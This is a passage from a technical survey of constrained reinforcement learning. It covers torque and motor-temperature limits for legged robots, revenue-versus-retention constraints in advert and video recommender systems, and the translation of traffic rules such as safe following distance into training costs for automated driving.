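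Six of these limit how often something happens. The joints should rarely leave their permitted ranges of angle, speed and torque, the body should rarely touch the ground or tilt too far, and the feet should mostly keep to the chosen gait. The other five limit averages, such as how fast the feet slip and how high they rise. Several of the limits can come directly from the robot's description file. The torque constraint, for example, lets the joints exceed the motors' specified torque at most 2.5 percent of the time.

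Instead of a multiplier, the method adds a *logarithmic barrier* for each constraint to the objective:

$$J_R(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_k \log\bigl(\alpha_k - J_{C_k}(\pi)\bigr)$$

The barrier is almost flat when the cost is far below its threshold and drops steeply as the cost nears the threshold, so a constraint that the robot easily meets has almost no effect on training. The number t sets how sharp the drop is. Kim and colleagues chose this approach over Constrained Policy Optimization because that method's computing time grew in proportion to the number of constraints, while that of their own method hardly changed.

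A barrier is undefined for a policy that is over the limit, as untrained policies usually are, so the method temporarily raises the limit to just above the policy's current level. For example, if joints are outside their range 10 percent of the time and the limit is 2.5 percent, the next update uses a limit of 10.05 percent. The barrier's steep slope then pushes the percentage down.

The researchers trained seven simulated robots this way, from small four-legged machines to the 1.9-metre humanoid Atlas. After 1.6 billion training steps, 1,600 times as many as Tessler and colleagues used, all seven met every constraint. Joints exceeded the motors' torque range at most 0.4 percent of the time. Two of the policies also ran on real four-legged robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, over stairs, loose planks and leaves. Raibo climbed slippery slopes of about 32 degrees at 1 metre per second, roughly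 twice as fast as in earlier work.

To compare tuning effort, the team also applied a 12-term reward, carefully tuned for Raibo, to Anymal C, which weighs twice as much and has differently shaped legs. Anymal C followed commands poorly and held its joints far from their normal positions. With constraints and three reward terms, the transfer worked without manual changes to the weights. This is a stronger test than a comparison with a few arbitrary weights, because the 12-term reward had worked well on Raibo.

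The researchers still had to do some tuning. They scaled limits on foot height to each robot's size and chose Atlas's joint ranges partly by watching videos of it online. One barrier setting worked for all seven robots, but making the barrier ten times sharper caused Raibo to break its limit on unwanted body movement.

The researchers retuned only the reward weight on torque by hand across the seven robots. It ranged from 0.001 for Atlas to 0.03 for Mini-cheetah, even before an automatic correction for mass. A separate constraint keeps torque within the motors' range, and it carried over easily because each robot's description file contains that range. No such file contains the right average torque for walking, so the researchers left average torque in the reward and found its weight by trial and error.

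### Standing up without a reward

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, set the reward to zero, so only the constraints remain in the Lagrangian and their multipliers weight the goals against each other. Their robot, Sony's Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels and must stand up from an arbitrary pose without damaging itself.

The researchers set five kinds of constraint. At the end of the task, the hip joints must be within 0.001 radians and the legs within 1 millimetre of the target, and the body must be level. The robot must also never fall, touch the floor with its body or swing a leg faster than 2 radians per second. The limit on leg speed is the closest of these to a limit on wear. Adding it reduced the average fastest swing in one test from 8.9 to 1.1 radians per second, but made the robot's final pose slightly less accurate.

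For comparison, Ishihara and colleagues designed five ordinary rewards, each combining a term for pose with a penalty for falling. None of them got the robot upright, but a policy trained on only the pose and fall constraints did. They don't claim that no reward could work, and five attempts cover very few of the possible rewards. The choice of algorithm also mattered, since PPO-Lagrangian and a method that ends the episode after violations both failed on the same task. With constraints, the designers didn't have to choose weights, but they still needed a learning algorithm that could cope with weights that changed during training.

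Using the policy trained with all five kinds of constraint, the real robot stood up from all 19 starting poses, including 9 difficult ones that were not in the simulated tests. The approach suits standing up because the task has a definite end state. The approach can't directly express a goal such as walking as fast as possible, because it treats all policies that meet the constraints as equally good.

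### Heat that builds up slowly

Neither of these studies limits motor temperature, though overheating often stops legged robots. Ségas and colleagues report that a Go2 walking in a 27 °C room, with the manufacturer's controller and no load, shut down after about two hours with charge left in its battery. Several groups worked on this problem in 2026.

Training a robot to avoid overheating is difficult because motors take tens of minutes to heat up, while a training episode lasts seconds. Ségas and colleagues calculate that an extra 10 watts of heat would eventually raise a motor's temperature by about 20 degrees, but raises it by only half a degree in the first 20 seconds. A reward based on temperature is therefore almost the same for a gait that will overheat the robot as for one that won't.

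Qian and colleagues penalised how fast the motors heat up instead. The closer a motor is to 60 °C, the more slowly it must heat up to avoid a penalty, and above 60 °C it must cool down. They added a thermal model to the simulator, gave the policy the motor temperatures as inputs and started many episodes with the motors already close to the limit. They then tested the policy on a Unitree A1 carrying 3 kilograms at 1 metre per second. A policy trained without the penalty stopped after about 7 minutes when a front knee motor overheated. The new policy ran for about 27 minutes, until the battery was empty. The starting temperatures differed between the runs because the tests took place outdoors.

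In simulation, the cooler gait held the body higher, so the same joint torque supported more weight. The comparison policy's reward had no torque term, so any penalty on effort might have produced part of the gain.

Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, found that a single policy for both walking and cooling made the robot move cautiously even when its motors were cold. When they trained the policy with a heat penalty on difficult terrain, the robot ended up standing still. They therefore trained an ordinary walking policy first, froze it, and trained a second network to correct its actions as the motors warmed up. A separate penalty kept the corrections small.

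On a 650-metre outdoor route with stairs and slopes, the walking policy alone overheated an A1 carrying a 3-kilogram load in about 5 minutes. With the corrections, the robot finished the route in about 13 minutes, and its motors stayed below 50 °C. In simulated trials that began at 58 °C, the corrections cut overheating from about 70 percent of trials to below 10 percent. But the robot drifted off its path in about 70 percent of the trials on stairs and 45 percent of those on slopes. The designers had not specified how far it could stray to stay cool, so the relative weights of the reward terms determined the distance.

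Ségas and colleagues avoid the delay by predicting the temperature at which each motor would settle if the robot kept the same gait indefinitely, which is where the motor loses heat as fast as it produces it. Their thermal model calculates these temperatures from squared torques and joint speeds averaged over about a second, so a change of gait affects the reward almost immediately. The policy doesn't need the current temperatures as input. The model's error averaged less than 1 °C over 21 test runs that weren't used to fit it.

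The reward also has to focus on the hottest motor, because one overheated motor stops the whole robot. The predicted temperatures first become scores $x_i$, from 0 at 40 °C to 1 at 80 °C. The penalty is then proportional to

$$\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{12} x_i^{20}\Bigr)^{1/20}.$$

If one motor is heading for 80 °C and the other eleven for 48 °C, this comes to 0.88. If all twelve are heading for about 51 °C, the same average, it comes to 0.27.

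| Study | Robot and load | Without thermal reward | With thermal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | A1, 3 kg, flat ground | Overheated after about 7 min | Battery empty after about 27 min |
| Wan and colleagues | A1, 3 kg, mixed terrain | Overheated after about 5 min | Finished route in about 13 min |
| Ségas and colleagues | Go2, 5 kg, flat ground | Overheated after 19 min | Battery empty after 174 min |
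| Ségas and colleagues | Go2, no load, factory circuit | Overheated after 111 min | Battery empty after 193 min |

A much simpler change might have achieved a good part of the jump from 19 to 174 minutes. In simulation with a 5-kilogram load, the hottest motor was heading for 131 °C under the original policy. A stronger penalty on squared torque brought this down to 80 °C and the thermal reward to 72 °C, so the simpler penalty gave 51 of the 59 degrees of improvement. Since 80 °C is below the shutdown temperature, the robot might have emptied its battery with that penalty too, though with little margin. Ségas and colleagues tested only the original policy and the thermal one on the real robot.

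### When a reward term is enough

None of these three heat studies solves a CMDP. Qian and colleagues call their penalty a thermal-constraint reward, but it is one of 12 reward terms, with a fixed weight of 2. Wan and colleagues also use fixed weights, as do Ségas and colleagues. Their robots still ran for much longer, so a constraint is evidently not necessary for keeping motors cool.

This is weaker evidence against constraints than it may seem, because Ségas and colleagues had to tune only one weight, which takes little compute. They tried three values for the weight on the thermal reward. At 0.1, the reward did no better than the torque penalty. At 0.3, the motors ran a little cooler than at 0.2, but the robot followed commands less accurately, so they chose 0.2. The grid search by Roy and colleagues failed when it had to find three weights at once, and Kim and colleagues had 11 requirements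 to balance.

The search for a weight was also a search for a safe margin below the shutdown temperature. That temperature is known, and the predicted final temperature is available at every step, so an engineer could require that prediction to stay below a limit such as 75 °C. Training would then find the weight for each robot.

Ségas and colleagues trained with loads from 0 to 5 kilograms, so a limit on average motor heating across all episodes would let cool, unloaded runs offset loaded ones that overheat. The designer would need a separate limit for heavy loads, or a limit on the share of episodes in which any motor is on course to exceed 75 °C.

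### Whether average torque measures wear

Average torque has a similar weakness because a short period of high torque can give the same average as a longer period of low torque. The next table compares three torque patterns with the same average, assuming that the joint turns at the same speed throughout and that load on the bearing is proportional to torque.

| Torque | Average | Heat in the windings | Bearing fatigue |
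|---|---|---|---|
| 25% all the time | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% for half the time | 25% | 2 | 4 |
| 100% for a quarter of the time | 25% | 4 | 16 |

All three patterns just meet a limit of 25 percent, but the last produces four times as much heat as the first and wears out the bearing 16 times as fast. A policy can even increase wear while reducing its average torque, if it applies low torque most of the time and high torque occasionally.

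Averaging over joints also hides heavy load on individual motors. A humanoid with 17 joints could run four of them constantly at full torque and rest the other thirteen, and its average would be 23.5 percent. Real robots also concentrate load on a few joints. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W*, Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026) found that a Go2 with wheels on its feet overheated at the hips because its legs gradually spread outwards as it rolled. They trained a policy that periodically lifts its feet, which distributes the load over more joints. The robot then completed a route of about 2.8 kilometres without stopping to cool down.

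Simulations by Ségas and colleagues suggest that squared torque is a reasonable measure of heat. It is incomplete, though, because their temperature predictions became noticeably worse when they left out the heat from joint speed.

Reducing heat can increase other kinds of wear. With the cooler gait that Qian and colleagues trained, the robot took more frequent steps with about the same peak force on each, so its gears absorbed more impacts per minute. A robot that walks 10 kilometres on a charge instead of 1.1 also puts about nine times as many turns on its bearings.

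Tessler and colleagues measured torque and assumed that lowering it would make motors last longer. The heat studies recorded temperatures and the time until protective shutdown, which happens before a motor fails. Testing whether any of these policies makes a robot last longer would require running motors and gearboxes to failure under different gaits, or at least measuring the play in the gears after a few hundred hours.

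Even without such tests, an engineer can choose a better cost than average torque. Squared torque would track heat, and torque cubed and multiplied by joint speed would track bearing fatigue, with a separate threshold for each joint. The humanoid would then have 34 constraints, about three times as many as Kim and colleagues used. Manufacturers' load ratings are a natural place to get the thresholds, but most give a part's life under steady load and don't cover the shocks of walking.

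## Protecting long-term engagement in recommender systems

Like motor wear, much of the damage a recommender system can do to its own audience appears long after training has ended. An advert earns money and a provocative video gets clicks within seconds. If either makes people like the service a little less, some will stop coming back, but perhaps not for weeks, and nobody can trace the loss to a single item. A policy trained on immediate revenue or clicks therefore learns from the gain but not the loss. Including later visits in the return doesn't solve this by itself, because discounting gives distant visits very little weight.

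### What more adverts do to users

*Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) measured the trade-off between advertising revenue and engagement on an Android app store in Asia. For 66 days, more than 5 million randomly assigned users saw between one and six adverts above their search results. Going from one advert to six raised revenue per user by 43 percent. Heavier advertising also reduced app installs by up to 5 percent and daily engagement by up to 2.2 percent.

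Engagement was still falling among users who saw four or more adverts, so a longer experiment would probably have found a larger loss. The store also has over 70 percent of its market, so annoyed users have few alternatives. A service with more competitors might lose more users.

With extra adverts, searches per user rose by up to 3 percent, probably because people had to search more to find the app they wanted. A company that counted searches as engagement would have wrongly concluded that the adverts improved its service.

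Training a recommender for either revenue or engagement tends to harm the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025) reports live tests of different rewards at Pinterest. A reward based only on estimated revenue raised revenue but generally lowered engagement. An alternative reward increased clicks, including those lasting over 30 seconds, but reduced revenue.

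### Two ways to write the constraint

A company can maximise either revenue or engagement while keeping the other above a set minimum. *Constrained Multi-Slot Optimization for Ranking Recommendations* (2016) maximises engagement, in the form of expected clicks on a feed, while keeping revenue above a set level.

In an invented example, a feed can carry one, two, three or four adverts per page, earning 50, 80, 100 or 110 units of revenue respectively. Next-day retention, the share of users who come back the next day, is 61, 60, 58 or 55 percent. One version of the system maximises revenue while keeping retention at 58 percent or more, so it shows three adverts. The other maximises retention while keeping revenue at 80 or more, so it shows two.

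| Situation | Maximise revenue, retention at least 58% | Maximise retention, revenue at least 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 adverts: revenue 100, retention 58% | 2 adverts: revenue 80, retention 60% |
| Advert prices double | 3 adverts: revenue 200, retention 58% | 1 advert: revenue 100, retention 61% |
| Advert prices fall by a quarter | 3 adverts: revenue 75, retention 58% | 4 adverts: revenue 82.5, retention 55% |
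| Users tolerate adverts less | 1 advert: revenue 50, retention 59% | 2 adverts: revenue 80, retention 57% |

In the last row, retention at the four advert levels has dropped to 59, 57, 54 and 50 percent.

Under normal conditions, it hardly matters whether the floor is on retention or revenue. A revenue floor of 100 would also lead to three adverts, and either version can reach any point on the trade-off with the right threshold. They behave differently when conditions change. With a floor on retention, the company's revenue rises and falls with advert prices, while a floor on revenue gives users fewer adverts when prices are high and more when they are low. A floor on retention therefore suits a company that worries about losing its audience in a weak market.

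The floor on retention is harder to enforce because retention takes longer to observe than revenue. Measuring a retention rate of about 60 percent to within a tenth of a percentage point takes nearly a million users. Large platforms have enough users, but they still have to wait to see who returns. A multiplier that depends on next-day retention can change once a day, and one that depends on 30-day retention can change only about once a month if each update uses a new group of users. Fifty monthly updates would take more than four years.

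### Stand-ins for lost engagement

Companies therefore tend to limit a stand-in that they can measure immediately, the simplest being the number of adverts. *Hierarchically Constrained Adaptive Ad Exposure in Feeds* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a system on the shopping app Taobao that caps the share of adverts among all items shown over a period such as a day. Separate rules set the highest position an advert may take and the smallest gap between two adverts.

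For each page request, the system estimates v, the value that a set of adverts adds compared with showing none. If w is the number of adverts, it chooses the arrangement with the highest

$$v - \rho\, w ,$$

where ρ is the minimum value that an extra advert must add. Suppose one advert adds 3 units of value to a page and two add 5. The system shows two adverts if ρ is 1, one if ρ is 2.5 and none if ρ is 4. A feedback controller adjusts ρ during the day to keep the overall share within the cap, so ρ works like a Lagrange multiplier. It lets the system show more adverts to people who mind them less, which a fixed number per page can't do. But v itself is a weighted sum of advertising value and recommendation value, and someone still has to choose that weight.

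The video platform Bilibili uses stricter limits. *Constraint-Aware Generative Re-ranking for Multi-Objective Optimization in Advertising Feeds* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its system, which allows at most two adverts per page and requires a minimum distance between them. Before scoring, the system discards any arrangement that breaks a rule, so it needs no multiplier. The score adds expected revenue and engagement and subtracts a penalty for each advert.

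These limits also save computing time. Twenty items can appear in about 2.4 quintillion orders, but there are few ways to insert up to two adverts into an already ordered list. Li and colleagues report gains in both revenue and engagement from live tests. They also prove that the system chooses the best permitted page if it checks all of them. The search they describe doesn't check them all, because it picks the best page with one advert before it tries adding a second.

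Limits on the number of adverts treat all adverts alike, although a useful one may do no harm. *Supervised Learning-enhanced Multi-Group Actor Critic for Live Stream Allocation in Feed* (2024) instead bases its limit on how users respond. The system decides whether to insert a live stream into a feed of short videos. Its designers were concerned that a policy trained on immediate feedback would insert too many and reduce retention, so they require that users spend longer on the live stream than on the average video in the same request. This condition can be checked within minutes, but a live stream that holds someone's attention today can still make the app less appealing to them next month.

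### Weights in place of limits

Some of the largest recent systems don't use a constraint at all. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Session-Level Dynamic Ad Load Optimization using Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Meta chooses between a low and a high number of adverts for each session, meaning each period of continuous use. The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{revenue}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{engagement}} ,$$

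with a weight α that the designers set in advance.

Reinforcement learning helps because sessions affect each other. A person who saw many adverts in the morning may react badly to more in the afternoon, and a model with data only from the afternoon would attribute the reaction to the wrong cause. Liu and colleagues include earlier advert decisions in the state so that the policy can account for them. They trained the policy on recorded data, without experimenting on users. In live tests after launch, the system reduced the loss of engagement by a double-digit percentage compared with the previous system at the same level of advertising.

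That is a better trade-off, but like any fixed weight, α doesn't guarantee that engagement stays above a particular level.

Rashid and Yoganarasimhan also weighted revenue and user outcomes in a system they built for the app store. For each search term, the system scores each possible number of adverts by a weighted sum of recent revenue and installs, then picks the number with the highest score. Over 22 days, it served 22.3 million users. It earned about as much as always showing five adverts, and users installed about 3 percent more apps.

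Much of the gain came from varying the number of adverts between searches. The system showed fewer adverts for search terms whose adverts rarely led to an install. For brand names such as WhatsApp, it showed more when the brand itself was advertising and fewer when it wasn't. The best single number of adverts for all searches also rose from three in the experiment to five during the deployment, so a number chosen once would soon have been out of date.

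Any system with a retention floor could borrow this design's practice of keeping ten percent of users in groups that each see a fixed number of adverts. Because each person stays in one group, the company can compare how often the groups come back and detect slow effects that would be hidden if the number of adverts changed from search to search. In this deployment, however, the score used installs to measure what users get, and 22 days is too short to show much about retention.

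### Turning lost engagement into a cost

Companies can get closer to a real limit on lost engagement by estimating how much each advert drives each person away. *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025) describes how Snap withholds certain types of advert from randomly chosen users, compares their engagement with everyone else's, and then trains models to predict the loss for each individual. Snap runs 18 of these models every week on hundreds of millions of users.

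Snap uses the predictions to adjust the value of each candidate advert, but a CMDP could also use them as its cost. If c is the predicted number of visits lost when a person sees an advert, a policy could maximise revenue while keeping the total predicted loss below a threshold. Training would no longer have to wait for people to leave. The company would still need to compare the predictions with actual retention, because the policy will favour adverts whose harm the models underestimate.

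Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has tested constrained training on a related problem, paying users to stay. In *Generative Optimization for Incentivized Advertising with Global Level Constraints*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study how much money or virtual currency to offer each person for engaging with adverts. The constraint sets a minimum return on investment, so that the payments bring in enough revenue to justify them. A single policy covers a range of required returns, so the company can change the minimum without retraining when its budget changes. In tests on recorded data and in a simulation that included user fatigue, the method improved long-term revenue and retention and broke the constraint much less often than the alternatives.

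Of these systems, this one comes closest to a constrained problem involving both revenue and retention. But its constraint protects the company's money, and retention is one of the benefits. None of the systems above sets a minimum level of retention.

### Watch time with floors on other reactions

Kuaishou's best-known constrained system recommends short videos. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) introduced it, and *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) developed it further. The system tries to maximise the total time people spend watching while keeping other reactions, such as likes, follows and shares, above minimum levels.

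Watch time and shares are both forms of engagement, and neither the objective nor the constraints include revenue, so this case does not trade engagement against revenue. The system is still relevant because the sparse reactions cause a problem that any retention constraint would also have.

In the public dataset the team used, people clicked on 38 percent of the videos they saw, liked 1.6 percent and commented on 0.24 percent. Watch time is available for every video. When a single network predicts the sum of these signals, the frequent ones outweigh the rare ones. The team therefore trained a separate critic for each signal, which also let them use different discount factors. In live tests, 0.95 worked best for watch time and 0 for interactions.

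Another reason the 2023 paper gives for not using ordinary Lagrangian training is that a grid search over several multipliers takes too long. RCPO avoids such a search but needs a threshold, which the team found hard to specify in practice, according to a footnote in the 2022 paper. The lack of thresholds was probably a more basic obstacle than the search time.

The team's solution has two stages:

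1. For each secondary signal, such as shares, train a policy that maximises only that signal.
2. Train the main policy to maximise watch time while staying close to the policies from the first stage.

With one secondary signal, the second stage aims for the policy

$$\pi(a|s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{secondary}}(a|s)\; e^{A(s,a)/\lambda} .$$

Here A(s, a) is the *advantage*, the extra watch time from an action compared with the policy's average. Suppose the first-stage policy picks video X with probability 0.8 and video Y with probability 0.2, and Y's advantage is 1 unit higher. With λ = 10, the main policy picks Y 22 percent of the time, close to the first-stage policy's 20 percent. With λ = 1 it picks Y 40 percent of the time, and with λ = 0.2, 97 percent.

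This formula contains no floor, so a policy can be close to one that gets many shares and still get fewer than the company wants. The team also used the same fixed λ for all signals. Of the five values they tried offline, 0.0001 gave the best interactions, and larger values reduced both watch time and interactions. The problem is a CMDP, but the solution is closer to a fixed-weight penalty that discourages the policy from moving too far from the first-stage policies.

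### Offline and live results

The offline test used recorded behaviour from about 27,000 users. The researchers estimated how each new policy would have done by giving more weight to records in which the app had shown what the policy would have chosen. Compared with a policy that imitated the recorded recommendations, the two-stage method raised watch time by 2.2 percent, likes by 19 percent and comments by 16 percent, and reduced dislikes by 19 percent. The version of RCPO tested raised watch time by 1.7 percent but increased dislikes by 28 percent. The two dislike figures are the least certain because dislikes are the rarest signal, at about one in 2,000 videos.

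In the live test, each method ran on a random group of users for one day. The table shows the change relative to the app's existing ranking model.

| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of watch time and interactions | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| First stage only (interactions) | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Both stages | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

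The two-stage method increased watch time the most and kept about two thirds of the gain in shares. Comments fell under every method. The team considers changes of 0.1 percent in watch time and 1 percent in interactions such as comments statistically significant, so the 0.619 percent drop in comments may be chance. If the drop is real, the policy would have violated a constraint against any fall in comments.

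The 2023 paper labels the first row RCPO, but the 2022 paper gives the same four numbers for an ordinary algorithm trained on a weighted sum with a fixed weight. The live test therefore shows that the two-stage method beat one fixed weighting, but not whether it would beat RCPO with a multiplier that adjusts to a threshold.

### Training on the time until users return

The system above is based on the assumption that more watch time eventually means more returning users. Kuaishou has also trained a policy directly on user return. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, RLUR. Its main signal is the *return time*, the gap between the end of one session and the start of the next. RLUR trains the policy to minimize the discounted sum of these gaps.

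Kuaishou already has models that predict how each person will react to each video, such as how long they will watch and whether they will like, share or comment. The app ranks videos by a weighted sum of eight such predictions. For every request, RLUR's policy picks the eight weights, each between 0 and 4, rather than choosing videos directly. It picks them according to how soon people come back. Engineers would otherwise search for these weights by trial and error, with no clear way to tell how many seconds of watching are worth as much as one share.

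Return time is difficult to learn from for several reasons. The first is that it arrives hours or days after the videos that influenced it, and only once per session. RLUR discounts only from one session to the next, so that discounting doesn't shrink the credit given to early requests within a session. It also gives the policy some immediate reward for watch time and interactions, and a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations.

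Return time is also noisy, because a holiday or a busy day at work affects it more than any recommendation does. RLUR reduces this noise by comparing each return time with a prediction for that session. A model estimates the probability p that the person will come back within a reference time $T_\beta$, which is long enough to cover 60 percent of all returns. The signal is then

$$\frac{T}{(1-p)\,T_\beta} ,$$

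with a maximum of 3. The denominator is a lower bound on the expected return time. Suppose the reference time is 20 hours and two people both come back after 7 hours. For an occasional user with p = 0.3, the denominator is 14 hours and the signal is 0.5, which is good because lower is better. For a frequent user with p = 0.9, the denominator is 2 hours and the signal reaches its maximum of 3. The same gap counts as a success for one person and a failure for the other.

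Frequent users produce far more data than occasional ones and have different habits. RLUR uses a separate policy for each group so that frequent users don't dominate training.

Kuaishou compared RLUR with its previous way of searching for the weights in a long live test. The improvement grew slowly for 80 days, rose sharply until about day 100 and then levelled off, so a test of one or two weeks would have missed most of it. By the time it levelled off, people were opening the app 0.45 percent more often, and the number of daily users was 0.2 percent higher. Next-day retention had risen by 0.053 percent and seven-day retention by 0.063 percent. The changes are small, but on a service with 100 million daily users, 0.2 percent is 200,000 people.

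It isn't clear how much of the gain came from training on return time, since the policy also received immediate rewards. In a simulation, the previous method gave an average return time of 2.04 days. Training on return time alone lowered it to 1.96 days, and the full method lowered it to 1.89. About half of the simulated improvement came from the additional techniques, which include the immediate rewards.

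RLUR uses return time as an objective, but its critic could also be used to constrain return time. A policy for placing adverts could maximise revenue while keeping the predicted return time below a limit. The constraint's multiplier would change once a day as real return times come in.

### When coming back is not a good sign

All of these methods treat a user's return as a sign of satisfaction, but some people come back out of habit or because they find it hard to stop. Return time doesn't distinguish between these reasons, so RLUR counts it as an excellent result when someone closes the app at two in the morning and opens it again five minutes later.

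Studies that ask users what they want have found that it differs from what they engage with. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking showed users more angry posts and more hostility towards their political opponents, and users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side. They did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected. A constraint that protects engagement would therefore also preserve the amplification of angry and hostile posts.

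Regulators have begun to treat some kinds of engagement as evidence of harm. In preliminary findings on TikTok in February 2026, the European Commission objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. It said that TikTok had disregarded indicators of compulsive use, including how often people open the app, which Kuaishou reports as a measure of success.

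A retention floor can still protect users from some harms. If a company fills its feed with adverts and people leave, the floor forces the company to show fewer. This works only if unhappy users leave, and many stay if their friends use the service or there is no good alternative. On the app store with 70 percent of the market, a sixfold increase in adverts reduced daily engagement by only about 2 percent.

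### Constraints based on what users say

A company can also constrain outcomes other than engagement. It could require that at least 80 percent of surveyed users call their time on the app well spent, or cap the share of teenagers who use it after midnight. It could also do both and set a minimum for retention. A CMDP allows this because each constraint has its own threshold, so the company doesn't have to decide how many minutes of watching make up for an hour of lost sleep.

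*Reward Constrained Interactive Recommendation with Natural Language Feedback* uses stated preferences in training. In its shopping task, people comment on each item in their own words, for instance to say what kind of shoe they want. A network learns to detect when a new recommendation contradicts an earlier comment, and the constraint limits the network's output. The system also rejects items that are very likely to contradict a comment before anyone sees them. This gave better recommendations than reinforcement learning without the constraint. But the method relies on specific comments after every item, and people rarely report how an app affects their lives.

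Survey responses are much sparser than even the rarest reactions on Kuaishou. To use them in training, a company would need a model that predicts the answers of everyone who wasn't asked. The policy would then be trained on predicted satisfaction, which doesn't always match users' actual satisfaction. Surveys in the app also miss users who have already quit in frustration, so the results would overstate satisfaction.

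An average can also hide harm to the people at greatest risk. Suppose a change to the feed raises wellbeing by 0.1 points for 98 percent of users and lowers it by 4 points for the other 2 percent. The average rises slightly, so the change would satisfy a floor on it. Protecting the smaller group would require a separate limit for heavy users, or a cap on the share of people whose score falls sharply.

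Stated preferences also have drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility decreased, but users might also have seen more posts they already agreed with. A designer could add another constraint for variety, but would then have to decide how much disagreement users should see.

Setting the threshold is also harder here than for a motor, where the manufacturer supplies a rating. There is no standard minimum for the share of users who don't regret their time on an app, and the company that sets this floor loses revenue if it sets it high. The company can even read from the Lagrange multiplier how much more it would earn by lowering the floor by one point.

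## Keeping traffic rules in automated driving

Designers of automated cars have an advantage over designers of recommenders because the law already sets many of the thresholds. For example, the permitted number of red lights run is zero. Few researchers use these thresholds in training. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that used the driving simulator CARLA. Its tables list 72 papers whose reward penalises collisions, but only 7 that penalise offences such as running a red light or ignoring a stop sign. Some other papers penalise speeding or crossing lane markings. Only 18 report a violation score for the trained policy, and these scores often include collisions and driving off the road.

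Training a policy only to avoid collisions does not teach it to stop at a red light when the road is empty. To teach it that rule, a designer has to translate the wording of the law into conditions a program can check.

### From a legal rule to a cost

Rule 126 of the UK Highway Code tells drivers to leave enough space to stop safely if the vehicle in front suddenly slows down or stops. In the worst case, the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can and the car behind reacts a moment later. If the car travels at speed v, reacts after δ seconds and brakes at b, and the vehicle in front travels at $v_f$ and brakes at $b_f$, the car needs a gap of at least

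$$d_{\text{safe}} = v\,\delta + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 b_f} .$$

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the vehicle in front covers. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, with a separate one for cases where the two vehicles would collide before either has stopped.

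Suppose both vehicles travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and brake at 6 metres per second squared, and the car behind reacts after one second. The safe gap is then 30 metres. If the vehicle in front has better brakes and slows at 8 metres per second squared, the gap rises to 49 metres. The Highway Code recommends a gap of at least two seconds on fast roads, which is 60 metres at this speed. All three are reasonable readings of the same rule, and the designer has to pick one.

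The rule also depends on conditions. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a base stopping distance by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road surface and vehicle type. A car in fog on an icy road therefore needs no more space than the worse of the two conditions would require alone. The Highway Code doesn't specify how to combine the factors, so this is the researchers' own interpretation.

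The next step is to say when the condition must hold. It can't hold at every moment, because another driver may cut in and leave the car too close through no fault of its own. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for such statements about time. It adds operators such as G ("always") and F ("at some point") to ordinary "and", "or" and "not", and they can have time limits. A first attempt at the rule might be

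$$\mathbf{G}\bigl(\text{gap} < d_{\text{safe}} \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}\; \text{gap} \ge d_{\text{safe}}\bigr),$$

meaning that whenever the gap is too short, the car must restore it within 3 seconds. But this has a loophole. A car could tailgate for 2.9 seconds, drop back for an instant and start again. A better version requires a safe gap at all times except in the 3 seconds after another vehicle cuts in.

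This version is easy to turn into a cost. At each step, the cost is 1 if the gap is too short and nobody has cut in during the last 3 seconds, and 0 otherwise. The state has to include the time since the last cut-in, because without it the state doesn't determine whether the agent is breaking the rule. The cost could also be the missing distance in metres.

Some versions of temporal logic also give a whole trip a score, such as the smallest value of the actual gap minus the safe gap. A score of 4 means the car always had at least 4 metres to spare. The score is useful for comparing trips, but it is a minimum rather than a sum, so it doesn't fit the usual form of a CMDP unless the state includes the lowest value so far.

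### Removing forbidden actions

A limit on an average suits comfort, because one extra lane change makes a journey only slightly less pleasant and a quiet stretch later can make up for it. It doesn't suit rules such as stopping at red lights. Stopping at nine doesn't make up for running the tenth, and across a large fleet even a very low average allows thousands of violations. For such rules, designers can remove the forbidden actions before the policy chooses.

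*Q-learning* is a standard method for choosing from a short list of actions. It learns a number Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The policy picks the action with the highest Q. The simplest filter removes any action that would break a rule and picks the one with the highest Q from the rest.

*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) shows that this filter can lead to poor earlier choices. In its example, adapted here to roads, a car can turn left or right at a junction. The left road leads to a bus lane with a return of 3 and a slow queue with a return of 1. The right road has a return of 2. Ordinary Q-learning gives the left road a value of 3, so the car turns left. The filter blocks the bus lane only after the turn, which leaves the car in the queue with a return of 1.

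Their remedy is to apply the filter during training too. Each update moves Q(s, a) towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a' \in S(s')} Q(s', a'),$$

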